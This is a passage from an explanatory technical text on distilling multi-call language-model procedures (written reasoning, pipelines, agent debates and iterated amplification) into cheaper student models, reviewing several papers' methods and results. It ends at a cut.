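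The student's accuracy rose from 8.1% to 22.0%. PaLM scored 56.9%, so the student closed a little over a quarter of the gap. The 8.1% figure is slightly ambiguous, because the paper describes that model in one place as trained on the answers alone and in another as untrained. Many of the student's remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. When a calculator program corrected each equation as it appeared, the score rose to 38.2%.

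Unlike the summarisers that learned most of their task from ten or twenty examples, the student improved substantially with more data, scoring 6.3% with 213 worked solutions and 11.2% with 1,067. The method did not help on every task. On questions that require factual knowledge as well as reasoning, the student trained on PaLM's reasoning scored 67.2%, slightly below the 68.1% baseline. On the last-letters puzzle, students trained on two-word examples got nothing right when given three or four words, with or without written steps.

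Small students can do poorly even when trained on written reasoning. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, such students scored 3.1% on GSM8K with 0.3 billion parameters, 4.7% with 1.3 billion and 6.8% with 6.7 billion. The largest reached 33.3% on a set of simpler word problems, so the method had some use. Writing out the steps reduces what the model must do at once, but it still has to choose the right step each time.

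Training on written reasoning saves money because a smaller model generates each token, but it does not shorten the output. If the teacher is a multi-call procedure, the student can write the drafts and sub-answers in a single reply. It then processes the input only once but still has to generate most of the text.

More recent work trains students on much longer working. DeepSeek released Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the output of its reasoning model R1, and researchers still study them, for example in *Oops, Wait* (2026). The students in the experiments with about a thousand worked solutions are also of this kind. In Deng and colleagues' version of GSM8K, the working is a few equations, typically about twenty tokens, whereas Hu and colleagues' student of DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 16,600 tokens per attempt on competition problems. These students can do mathematics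 that was far beyond T5, but they are cheap only compared with a larger model that writes just as much.

### Removing the working a little at a time

Deng and colleagues took the opposite approach and tried to remove the written steps without losing the calculation. They first trained a model to write the full working and the answer. Then they deleted the first few tokens of the working from every training example, continued training, and repeated this until only the question and the answer remained.

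To multiply 12 by 34, for instance, the model adds 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360 to get 408. Deng and colleagues write all the digits in reverse order, which makes carrying easier, so the working is "8 4 + 0 6 3" and the answer "8 0 4". At first the model learns to write all six tokens of working. At the next stage it must skip the 8 and start from the 4, and later it must start from the plus sign. After six stages it must go straight from the question to the answer.

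In the notation used earlier, with *m* tokens of working *z*, the loss after the removal of *s* tokens is

−log *q*(*z*ₛ₊₁, …, *z*ₘ, *y* | *x*).

The number removed after *t* training updates is

*s* = ⌊Δ*t*/*T*⌋,

where *T* is the number of updates in one pass through the data, Δ is the number of tokens removed per pass, and the brackets mean rounding down. Deng and colleagues set Δ to 8. About 2% of the time, they also removed one or more extra tokens at random, so that the model had some practice at the next stage before it arrived.

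The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models trained on answers alone, by gradual removal, and to write the full working.

| Task | Model | Answers alone | Gradual removal | Full working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 29 | 100 | 100 |
| 5-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 1 | 95 | 100 |
| 7-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| 9-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 0 | 99 | 100 |
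| GSM8K | GPT-2 Small | 13 | 30 | 41 |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 Medium | 17 | 35 | 44 |
| GSM8K | Phi-3 3.8B | 28 | 31 | 74 |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 38 | 51 | 68 |

For nine-digit multiplication, the full working takes 246 tokens, and GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers. After training on answers alone, the network got nothing right. After gradual removal of the working, the same network got 99% right and ran eleven times as fast as the version that wrote its working. So 12 layers were enough for the calculation, but ordinary training on question–answer pairs had not taught the network to do it. This does not contradict the theorems, because the products of separate digits do not depend on each other, so much of a long multiplication can happen in parallel.

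On GSM8K, the method recovered between 43% and 67% of the benefit of written working for three of the models, but only 7% for Phi-3. Deng and colleagues do not explain the exception. Phi-3 had the highest score of the four when it wrote out its steps, so a better model will not necessarily do better with this method.

The training is also delicate. It failed when Deng and colleagues removed 16 tokens per pass instead of 8. Removing tokens from the end of the working did much worse than removing them from the start. They suggest this is because the model can spread the early steps across all the words of the question, but has only a few positions left for the last ones. Two runs on nine-digit multiplication differed only in the random seed, yet one learned the task and the other never recovered from a drop in accuracy.

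Removing the working gradually would take much more training for longer procedures. At 8 tokens per pass, nine-digit multiplication needs about 31 passes through 808,000 examples. Branch-Solve-Merge writes about 2,100 tokens per verdict, so removing them at that rate would take over 260 passes. The experimenter must also have saved the intermediate steps, which Yu and colleagues threw away. One compromise is to remove only part of the working. On 11-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small failed with no working at all, but with part of it removed, it was over 70% accurate and four times as fast as the version that wrote out all its working.

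Several related methods replace written steps with vectors instead of deleting them. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), a second network learns to predict the internal states of a teacher that writes out its reasoning, and the student uses those predictions. With GPT-2 Small as the student, the method got 97% of four-digit multiplications right but only 10% of five-digit ones. *SIM-CoT* (2025) compares later methods by what they train the model to match. Coconut feeds the model's last internal vector back in as its next input and supervises only the final answer. CODI matches a whole worked solution, and SIM-CoT supervises each hidden step separately, which makes training more stable. A model that feeds vectors back in writes fewer words, but it still runs several steps in sequence, so it does not answer directly as the Meta student did.

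### What recent models can do without working

Llama-2's 7.6% does not indicate how well current models can answer directly. Redwood Research's *recent llms can use filler tokens* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had to answer fairly easy competition problems immediately. It got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt added meaningless text, such as a row of counting numbers, before the answer.

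Filler of this kind gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but it cannot replace written steps because no result passes back to the bottom layer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports gains of up to 13 percentage points across 13 models, less than ordinary written reasoning provides. Extra computation may not explain all of the benefit, since in one test it remained when the filler positions had no access to the question. Fine-tuning also produced no benefit from filler that lasted into testing.

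In their direct-answer tests, Qwen3.5-397B, with ten examples in its prompt, got 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right without any working. It scored close to zero on problems with five to seven nested operations, where each result feeds into the next. The numbers in a four-digit product are larger, but more of the work can happen in parallel. We would expect this contrast from the theory, though the model may also just have seen more multiplication in training.

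Models still make mistakes with bigger numbers. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports scores for several models at different reasoning settings, counting an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits match. GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications and 98.4% of additions right at the maximum setting, but 14.2% and 76.6% at the minimum. DeepSeek v3.1 scored 63.6% on multiplication with reasoning and 20.2% without it.

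*AI-rithmetic* (2026) describes a simpler test in which models had to add two random numbers and write only the answer. Most made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits, and only a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code stayed accurate up to 100 digits. But a reasoning model asked for only the answer can still work through the problem privately first, so the results may overstate what some of the models can do without working.

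Current models can therefore answer a much wider range of problems without working than Llama-2 could, and a repeat of the Meta experiment with one of them would probably start from a much higher score. The score might also improve less, if the model could already answer the easier problems directly and still needed steps for the harder ones.

### Testing a procedure before distilling it

A practitioner can roughly judge whether direct answers will work by taking a few hundred inputs with known answers and counting, for each one, the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the previous step's result. This chain may be much shorter than the number of calls. Branch-Solve-Merge makes up to seven calls, but its five scores do not depend on each other, so the chain has three steps: choosing the criteria, scoring the answers, and combining the scores. The problem about Roger's tennis balls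 also has a chain of three steps, and a longer word problem may need six or seven.

The next step is to have the untrained student answer directly, with about ten questions and answers in the prompt, and compare its accuracy across chain lengths. A good way to do this, used by Baherwani and colleagues, is to switch off the reasoning setting and start the reply with "Answer:" so that the model can't write anything else first. If accuracy is mediocre at every length, the problem may be format, ambiguity or distracting material, which recorded pairs have a good chance of fixing. If accuracy is high for one link and close to zero for four, the procedure's written steps are probably necessary.

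Supplying some intermediate results helps separate the possible causes. For example, we can tell the student that the two cans hold 6 balls. If it then reaches 22, it can do the later steps and was failing to combine them with the first. If it fails even when only one calculation remains, it lacks the skill to do that calculation, and training it to write out the working may not help much either.

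The last stage is a small training run that fine-tunes one student on 250, 500 and then 1,000 recorded question-answer pairs, and another on the same questions with the working included. It tests both on new inputs, again sorted by chain length. With 200 inputs in a group, the standard error can be as high as 3.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little. If the direct-answer student improves only on short chains while the other improves on long ones too, several thousand more question-answer pairs are unlikely to help the direct-answer student on long chains.

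A model that does poorly after training on recorded questions and answers may still be able to learn to answer directly. GPT-2 Small scored zero on nine-digit multiplication after ordinary training, but 99% after training that gradually removed the intermediate steps. Still, a poor result suggests that recorded pairs alone are unlikely to work. Anyone who expects enough use to justify the more expensive method should save the intermediate steps while running the teacher, remove them gradually during training until accuracy begins to fall, and keep the rest.

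## Pipelines and teams of agents: copying each step or the whole

There are two ways to use a procedure's saved intermediate steps. The first keeps every call but lowers its price by training a cheap model for each, such as a small planner that passes its plan to a small coder. The second reduces the number of calls by training one model to do the whole job in a single reply. Researchers have tried both on pipelines, in which each call does a different job, and on teams of "agents", which are usually several calls to a model under separate instructions.

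The two designs are closer than they look. Suppose a pipeline turns a question *x* into a plan *z*₁, then a draft *z*₂, then an answer *y*. Separate students for the three calls minimise

−log *q*₁(*z*₁ | *x*) − log *q*₂(*z*₂ | *x*, *z*₁) − log *q*₃(*y* | *x*, *z*₁, *z*₂).

If the three students are the same model, this sum equals −log *q*(*z*₁, *z*₂, *y* | *x*), the loss for one model that writes the plan, the draft and the answer in a single reply. The two designs differ when each call has its own weights, when a call receives only part of the earlier text, or when something other than a language model, such as a search engine, runs between calls. A merged student can also skip *z*₁ and *z*₂ and answer directly.

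### A small model for every call

In *DSPy* (2023), Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues describe a programming framework that can train a model for each call automatically. A programmer writes the pipeline as a program made of modules and specifies only what goes into and comes out of each, such as "context, question → answer". The training then has three steps:

1. DSPy runs a teacher program, often the same pipeline with a larger model, and records the inputs and outputs of every module.
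2. It scores each run with a metric chosen by the programmer, such as a match with the known answer, and throws away the runs that fail.
3. It fine-tunes a small model on each module's inputs and outputs from the remaining runs.

The metric usually needs a correct answer only for the pipeline's final output, so nobody has to write example plans or search queries. Sometimes it needs no correct answers at all; in one example with unlabelled questions, it checks only that the answer appears in a retrieved passage. However, a run with a poor search query and a lucky answer also passes, and the poor query becomes a training example.

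The test in *DSPy* used HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles. The pipeline writes a search query, reads three passages, writes a second query based on them, reads three more and answers. The student was T5-Large, with 770 million parameters, and the teacher combined two copies of the pipeline running on Llama-2-13B-chat. After training with 200 labelled and 800 unlabelled questions, the T5 pipeline got 39.3% of 300 questions exactly right. On Llama-2-13B-chat, 17 times the size, the same pipeline got 34.7% with randomly chosen examples in its prompts and 42.0% after DSPy selected better ones. The difference between 39.3% and 42.0% is eight questions, which could be chance.

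Some of T5-Large's performance came from the search engine, which let it look up facts instead of recalling them. With search, it scored higher than GPT-3.5 without search, which got 34.3%. A merged student that answered from memory would have lost this advantage.

*MapCoder-Lite* (Lee, Cho and Choi, 2025) applied the same design to competitive programming, with a four-role pipeline. A retrieval call describes a suitable algorithm, a planning call turns it into steps, a coding call writes the program, and a debugging call repairs the program if it fails its tests. All four roles run on one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but each has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software switches in for that role. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, which has 16 million weights, an adapter of rank 32 consists of two thin matrices with 256,000 weights in total. The trained pipeline therefore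 needs 15.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 15.3 for the untrained one.

Lee and colleagues collected the training examples for retrieval and debugging from two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, and kept an example only if the final program passed all its tests. For planning and coding, they started from the small pipeline's failures. DeepSeek-V3 read the full record of a failed attempt, picked the role most responsible and gave it advice. That role then tried again, and if the new program passed, the researchers stored the corrected plan and code without the advice. This produced about 2,300 examples for retrieval, 1,100 each for planning and coding, and 4,200 for debugging. Collecting them took more than a week on two GPUs.

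The table shows how many problems each set-up solved on three test sets.

| Set-up | xCodeEval (106) | APPS (150) | CodeContests (165) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, one call | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| 7B pipeline, untrained | 14 | 9 | 10 |
| 7B pipeline, trained | 30 | 12 | 22 |
| 14B pipeline, untrained | 30 | 15 | 26 |
| 32B pipeline, untrained | 35 | 20 | 30 |

On xCodeEval, the untrained small pipeline did worse than a single call to the same model. One reason is that the retrieval and planning calls must write XML, a format with strict opening and closing tags, and the pipeline had 29 format failures. If each failure made it miss one problem, it solved 14 of the remaining 77, or 18%, about the same rate as a single call. Fixing the format alone might then have raised its total to about 19. The trained pipeline had no format failures and solved 30, so training probably improved more than its formatting.

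Most of the improvement came early in the pipeline. Training the retrieval role raised the number of problems solved from 14 to 20, and training the planner as well raised it to 28. Training the debugger and then the coder added one problem each. The trained coder wrote more programs that worked the first time (24 instead of 17), but the trained debugger had already been fixing many of the programs that failed at first.

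The paper also credits the rule of keeping only runs whose final program passed. It compares 20 problems solved under this rule with 18 under a filter that checked only the format. But the 18 came from training the retrieval role alone, and the 20 from training the planner and coder too, so the filter may not have caused the improvement. There is clearer evidence that the corrected failures helped, because replacing the larger models' plans and programs with the small pipeline's own corrected ones raised the total before debugging from 20 to 24.

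The trained pipeline makes roughly as many calls as before. On CodeContests, the 32B version averaged 19 calls and ten minutes per problem. The saving comes from using the 7B model, which takes about a quarter of the time per token. Lee and colleagues did not fine-tune the 7B model to write the successful programs in one call, so we don't know whether it still needs the four roles after some training.

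### Which steps copy well?

If some roles are easier to copy than others, it makes sense to train small models only for those. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Divide-or-Conquer?* on a pipeline with two calls. A splitter breaks a question into at most three sub-questions, and a solver answers them and then the original question. Wu and colleagues expected the splitter to be easier to copy, because splitting "who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" requires only understanding the sentence, while answering it requires knowing the two ages.

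The teacher was GPT-3.5 and the student was Vicuna-13B. The tests were GSM8K and DROP, a set of reading-comprehension questions that often involve counting or comparing. The GSM8K figures are percentages of correct answers, and the DROP figures are scores for word overlap with the right answer.

| Splitter | Solver | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 |
| Vicuna, untrained | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 |
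| Vicuna, trained | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, untrained | 28.1 | 21.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained to write sub-answers first | 49.0 | 13.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained to give the answer only | 5.5 | 53.2 |

The pipeline did about as well with a trained splitter as with GPT-3.5 in both roles. For a DROP question about how many field goals two teams kicked in the first half, untrained Vicuna generated subquestions about which teams were playing and who was ahead at the end. The trained splitter, like GPT-3.5, generated subquestions about how many field goals each team kicked in the first half.

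Wu and colleagues conclude that splitting a problem is easier to copy than solving it, but their table supports this less firmly than it first appears. On GSM8K, the untrained splitter was already within about two points of GPT-3.5, so the student had little to learn. The solver had much more to learn and closed 56% of its gap. On DROP, the solver failed when it had to write out the sub-answers, partly because it sometimes gave a sub-answer as its final answer. It came within three points of the teacher when trained on final answers alone, and scored 72.6, well above the teacher, when trained on the dataset's correct answers.

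The type of target therefore mattered as much as the role. Training on final answers worked for DROP, where the text contains most of what the solver needs, but failed for GSM8K, as it did for Yu and colleagues' student. Training on the written sub-answers worked for GSM8K but failed for DROP.

The splitter and the solver differed more clearly when Wu and colleagues trained them on one task and tested them on the other. They used correct answers to select the splitter's training examples and to serve as the solver's final targets.

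| Training and test | Trained splitter, GPT-3.5 solver | GPT-3.5 splitter, trained solver |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, then DROP | 51.1 (untrained: 47.1) | 8.0 (untrained: 21.3) |
| DROP, then GSM8K | 63.2 (untrained: 62.9) | 11.3 (untrained: 28.1) |

A splitter trained on DROP with the same selection of examples scored 58.0 on DROP, so the one trained on GSM8K achieved a little over a third of the same improvement over the untrained splitter. On GSM8K, the splitter trained on DROP was barely better than the untrained one. Both solvers, by contrast, did far worse than an untrained Vicuna on the other dataset. Part of that decline may come from writing answers in the format of the wrong task, but this is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to reuse a solver.

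The savings also depend on how much each role costs. Wu and colleagues estimate that splitting, the role that was safe to hand to a small model, accounted for 17% of the pipeline's cost on GSM8K and 43% on DROP. A small splitter cut the total cost by 17% and 40%, respectively, while a small solver would have cut it by 71% and 53%.

### Copying a debate into one model

In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) took the other approach and trained one model to replace a team. Their teacher is a debate among five copies of a model. Each copy first solves the problem alone. In the next round, it reads the other four solutions and revises its own. The debate runs for at most three rounds, and a further call summarises the result, so one question can take 16 calls. Reading adds computation, because *n* debaters read *n*(*n* − 1) solutions per round, or 20 for five debaters and 380 for twenty.

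The main teacher was Qwen3-32B. The students were Qwen3 models with 8, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. Luo and colleagues ran debates on two sets of school mathematics problems, one of competition problems and one of medical exam questions (MedMCQA), about 342,000 questions in all. They kept a debater's solution only if its answer matched the known one, and gave priority to solutions in which the debater had started wrong and corrected itself after reading the others. They trained students in three ways:

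- **Fine-tuning on reasoning.** The student learns to write a debater's successful solution, followed by the answer.
- **Fine-tuning on varied reasoning.** The student learns from up to three successful solutions to the same question. Another model chooses solutions that go about the problem differently.
- **Process-aware distillation.** A scoring model learns to give higher marks to reasoning steps that agree with the debate's consensus. The student then writes several solutions to a question and shifts towards the ones with above-average marks.

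Process-aware distillation is reinforcement learning. If a solution's total mark is *R*, and the group of solutions to that question has mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, its training signal is

*A* = (*R* − *μ*) / *σ*.

For example, marks of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 give signals of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The student becomes more likely to write solutions like the best of the four and less likely to write solutions like the worst. It learns from its own attempts, so it does not have to reproduce any debater's text. For an 8-billion-parameter student, this takes about 160 GPU-hours, compared with 6 for fine-tuning on single solutions.

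The next table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training on GSM8K debates. The answers-only column comes from a separate test in which Luo and colleagues trained students on the dataset's own answers, without reasoning or debate.

| Student | Before | Answers alone | Reasoning | Varied reasoning | Process-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 81.4 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.3 | 63.6 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
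| Gemma-7B | 51.1 | 56.6 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 59.6 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9 | 37.9 | 39.0 | 48.7 | 42.8 |

Training on answers alone made four of the five student models worse at mathematics, by 4 to 12 points. Process-aware distillation was the only method that improved all five, though four gained just 0.9 to 1.6 points. Training on varied reasoning cost a twentieth as much and produced larger gains for every student except Qwen3-8B, which it made slightly worse.

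Luo and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.8% over a single agent and describe the result as only slightly worse than the full debate. They plot the debate's scores but do not tabulate them, so it is hard to say what fraction of the debate's gain the students kept. The improvements also varied widely, and Gemma-7B, which gained 12 points or more with each of the three methods, accounts for much of the total.

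### How much did the debate contribute?

A student could have improved because Qwen3-32B is a stronger model, because the filter removed wrong answers, or because any extra training helps. The cleanest way to test the debate itself is to use the same model as teacher and student, as Yu and colleagues did. Five copies of Qwen3-8B debated, and another copy learned from them by process-aware distillation. Its score on GSM8K rose from 88.17% to 88.42%, or about three more problems out of 1,300. Both kinds of fine-tuning lowered the score.

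A second comparison supports the same conclusion. Luo and colleagues also tried self-distillation, in which a student learns from its own attempts without debate. It gained 0.99 points on GSM8K, while process-aware distillation gained 1.62. If the debate is the only difference between the two methods, it added 0.63 points, or about eight more problems solved.

Gemma-7B's large gain on GSM8K probably owes little to training on debates about mathematics. After process-aware distillation on debates about medical exam questions, it scored 63.4% on GSM8K, no worse than after training on debates about GSM8K itself. Luo and colleagues interpret results like this as evidence that general reasoning skill carries over. A simpler possibility is that Gemma learned to show its working and finish with a clear answer, which any good solution could have taught it. Luo and colleagues did not train a student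 on correct solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote alone, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

The results on medical questions raise more doubts. They show accuracy on MedMCQA after training on either dataset.

| Student | Before | GSM8K, answers alone | GSM8K, process-aware | MedMCQA, answers alone | MedMCQA, process-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59.7 | 60.1 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
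| Llama-3-8B | 56.9 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 60.4 | 60.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 49.3 | 49.0 | 49.7 | 57.1 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.3 | 43.7 | 44.4 | 49.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32.2 | 32.9 | 33.1 | 38.9 | 34.4 |

Students trained on GSM8K debates improved by an average of 1.5 points on medical questions, compared with 1.2 points when they were trained on GSM8K answers alone, so the gain is weak evidence that the debates' reasoning transfers to a new subject. Llama-3-8B gained almost four points either way, so it didn't need the debates. When the training questions were medical too, training on the dataset's answers alone worked much better than process-aware distillation for the three weakest students and about as well for the other two. Choosing among four options depends mostly on knowledge, and these students could apparently use little of the debates' reasoning.

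Luo and colleagues also took students trained on GSM8K and tested them on three tasks with open-ended answers. On a set of questions about meeting transcripts, Qwen3-8B's score for word overlap with the reference answers rose from 14.9 to 17.8. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained less than a point there, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model improved little on any of the three tasks. With ten or twenty debaters instead of five, the 8-billion-parameter student improved slightly, while the smallest one stayed level or got worse.

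The students partly learned style. Another language model rated the reasoning in a sample of solutions, apparently by the smallest student. After process-aware distillation, the ratings rose from 2.4 to 4.1 for checking intermediate results and from 1.9 to 4.0 for coherence, but the same student's accuracy on GSM8K rose by less than a point. Gudibande and colleagues saw something similar in students that learned to sound like ChatGPT. In the process-aware distillation paper's example of a debate, about counting coloured eggs, all five debaters added 5, 10, 9 and 3 and agreed on 27 from the start, so there was no disagreement for a student to learn from.

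### Procedures that add nothing to a small model

A student can learn only what the procedure adds, and with a small model the procedure may add nothing. Prajapati and Mohite (2026), in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, ran a five-role pipeline on a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A refiner restates the task, a planner lists the steps, a worker solves the problem, a checker looks for mistakes, and a judge writes the final answer. The paper compares this pipeline with a single call and with self-refinement, in which a second call checks the first call's answer. Token counts are averages per GSM8K question.

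| Set-up | GSM8K | HumanEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 75.0% | 96.3% | 295 |
| Five roles, JSON | 45.0% | 56.0% | 8,688 |
| Five roles, plain text | 82.0% | 81.7% | 3,098 |
| Two-call self-refinement | 86.2% | 66.5% | 416 |

The pipeline did worst when the roles passed their results to each other as JSON, a data format with named fields and strict punctuation. According to Prajapati and Mohite, the model produced faulty JSON 30% to 40% of the time. When that happened, the software passed the raw text to the next role, which had to work from fragments. Switching to plain text, with the roles unchanged, raised the mathematics score by 37 points. The JSON runs covered fewer questions (200 from GSM8K and 50 from HumanEval), but the smaller samples can't explain differences this large.

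Two-call self-refinement scored highest on mathematics, but nearly all of its advantage over the single-call method came from a different prompt, not the second call. With that prompt, the first call alone scored 85.4%, compared with 75.0% for the single-call method, and also beat the five-role pipeline. The second call corrected five of the 500 answers and made one correct answer wrong.

On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the second call repaired 4 programs and broke 51. The prompt had told the model always to present the finished function again, and the model rewrote programs that already worked. When Prajapati and Mohite removed that instruction, the second call repaired 2 programs and broke none, for a final score of 96.3%, the same as one ordinary call.

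This evidence covers only one model and two tests, and 96.3% seems high for a compressed model of this size. It is also hard to reconcile with *MapCoder-Lite*, whose trained four-role pipeline scored 82.9% on the same 164 tasks with the uncompressed model. Prompts and scoring differed between the two papers, but if both figures are right, one call to the untrained model beats the trained pipeline on easy tasks by a wide margin. On the hard CodeContests problems, a single call solved only 2 of 165, and the four roles helped even before training.

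*DSPy* provides similar evidence that a better prompt can remove most of the need for extra calls. One of its programs has the model solve a GSM8K problem five times and then compare the attempts. With simple prompts, GPT-3.5 scored 65.0% with this program and 50.0% with a single chain of reasoning. After DSPy chose good examples for both programs' prompts, the scores were 83.0% and 80.3%. For Llama-2-13B-chat, the five-attempt program's advantage shrank from 10 points to one. Recording the five-attempt program with simple prompts would therefore have produced a less accurate teacher than a single well-prompted call.

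The right baseline for a multi-call teacher is therefore the best single call to the same model, with an equally careful prompt. This comparison is still necessary when a filter removes the teacher's wrong solutions. Prajapati and Mohite's JSON pipeline could give a student correct solutions to 45% of GSM8K questions, but single calls would supply more at a thirtieth of the cost.

Procedures that bring in outside information are more likely to outperform a language model alone. *SolAgent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for writing smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. One agent writes the code, and another revises it after a test suite and a security scanner report problems. The loop's pass rate reaches 64.4%, compared with about 25% for language models alone. Chen and colleagues fine-tune Qwen3-8B on the successful runs to write a contract in one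 attempt. Much of the loop's gain presumably comes from the error messages, but a student that writes in one attempt receives none for its own code.

### Cost, inspection and accumulated error

How much merging saves depends on whether the calls repeat each other's work. In a debate, five copies of a model each solve the same problem up to three times, so a merged student writes one solution instead of up to fifteen. In a pipeline like MapCoder, the plan and the program are different texts, so a merged student must either write both or skip the plan. The student would still read less, because each call in the pipeline rereads the problem and the earlier results. On CodeContests, the 32B MapCoder pipeline read 5.1 million tokens and wrote 1.6 million.

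Separate calls are easier to inspect and repair. Because each role produced its own output, Lee and colleagues could see that the untrained pipeline failed on format and that planning was a weak point. They could also retrain one adapter alone. Wu and colleagues could pair their small splitter with GPT-4 as the solver, although the choice of splitter made little difference with that solver. A merged student that writes out its reasoning also leaves a record, but its planning can't be replaced separately. A merged student that answers directly leaves no record, which also matters for safety.

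With separate calls, errors build up from one call to the next, as they do over the steps of a long mathematics solution. Training can make each role more reliable, as when it eliminated MapCoder's format failures. Having the roles write plain text may achieve much of the same reliability without training, but it makes their output harder to check with software.

Each small model in a pipeline also has to work with the output of other small models. A coder trained only on a large model's plans may have had no examples with a missing step, but the 7B planner will produce some. That may be why corrected examples from the small pipeline's own runs worked better than the large models' plans and programs. Merging the roles into one student does not remove this problem, because the student still builds on its own earlier sentences, including the mistaken ones. However, the merged student has the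 original question in its context throughout and doesn't have to parse a format between steps. Process-aware distillation does more to address this problem because the student trains on its own attempts, which may be why it was the only method in *AgentArk* that did not make any student worse at GSM8K.

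## Repeating the cycle: iterated amplification experiments

Luo and colleagues stopped after training their students on the debates. To turn the experiment into iterated amplification, they would have needed to get five copies of a student to debate new questions, train a second student on the results, and repeat the process with the second student. If *p*₀ is the original model and *S* the procedure, the first student *p*₁ learns to reproduce *S*(*x*; *p*₀), the next student *p*₂ learns to reproduce *S*(*x*; *p*₁), and so on.

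Repeating the cycle works only if the procedure improves each new student, not just the original model. Suppose a debate raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 60%, and a student trained on the results reaches 58%. If a debate among copies of that student adds another ten points, and the next student keeps the same share of the gain, it reaches 66%. If the second debate adds only one point, the next student has almost nothing to gain, however well it copies the debate's results.

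A single round of distillation doesn't test whether the cycle can be repeated. Yu and colleagues' last-letters student got 98% of the questions right without the rephrasing procedure, so running the procedure on it could add at most two points. Their judging student learned to reply with a four-token verdict, so it may no longer write the list of criteria that Branch-Solve-Merge needs from its first call. In a repeated cycle, the student has to carry out every step of the procedure as well as give final answers.

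### Learning an algorithm from its pieces

Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by training their student on sub-questions as well as on the questions they came from. The student, *X*, was a small transformer trained from random weights. In the full scheme, a human expert, *H*, questions copies of *X* and combines their answers, as in Christiano's salt-and-sugar example. In the experiments, a short program replaced the human.

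One task concerns permutations. A permutation σ sends each of up to 64 items to a new position, and the question is where an item ends up after *k* applications, written σᵏ(*x*), for *k* up to 63. The program splits the question in half:

σ²ᵏ(*x*) = σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(*x*) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*))).

For example, a permutation σ of eight items might send 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 5, 5 to 3, 3 to 6 and 6 to 1. To find σ¹¹(1), *H* queries *X* for σ⁵(1) and gets 5, then queries it for σ⁵(5) and gets 7. *H* then looks up σ(7) to get the answer, 2. *X* learned fifth powers from squares in the same way, since σ⁵(1) = σ(σ²(σ²(1))). *H* can find squares and cubes without *X*, using two or three lookups, which always return the correct answer.

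*X* can therefore learn powers 2 and 3 first, then 4 to 7, 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63. Computing σ⁶³ by applying σ one step at a time takes 63 lookups, but the trained *X* outputs the result without any.

The training has no separate rounds. Four processes run at the same time:

1. *H* answers questions with help from *X*, and the software stores every decision that *H* makes.
2. A second network, *H′*, learns from these records to predict *H*'s sub-questions and final answers.
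3. *H′* takes over *H*'s role and answers many more questions with help from *X*, which produces recorded pairs.
4. *X* learns to give the recorded answers directly.

The predictor *H′* is there to save the expert's time. It has to keep learning throughout training because *X*'s answers change and *H* may respond to them differently. For stability, the copies of *X* that answer sub-questions use *X*'s weights averaged over about the last thousand training steps.

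| Task | Question | How *H* splits it | Calls to *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powers | Where does an item end up after *k* applications? | Two half-size powers, plus a lookup if *k* is odd | 7,000 |
| Assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of others? | Find the two variables it depends on, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Labelled trees | What is the label of the tree that contains this point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that | 20,000 |
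| Shortest path | How far is it from one point of a network to another? | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |
| Pattern sums | What does a function add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of network on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. The loop learned all five tasks at nearly the same speed with between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to *H*, roughly a thousandth as many. This reduced the expert's work but not the computation, because *X* still trained on an enormous number of questions and the loop used about twice as much computation for each one. The decompositions are only a few lines of code, and Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more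 examples of how to split a question.

### Small gains and small errors

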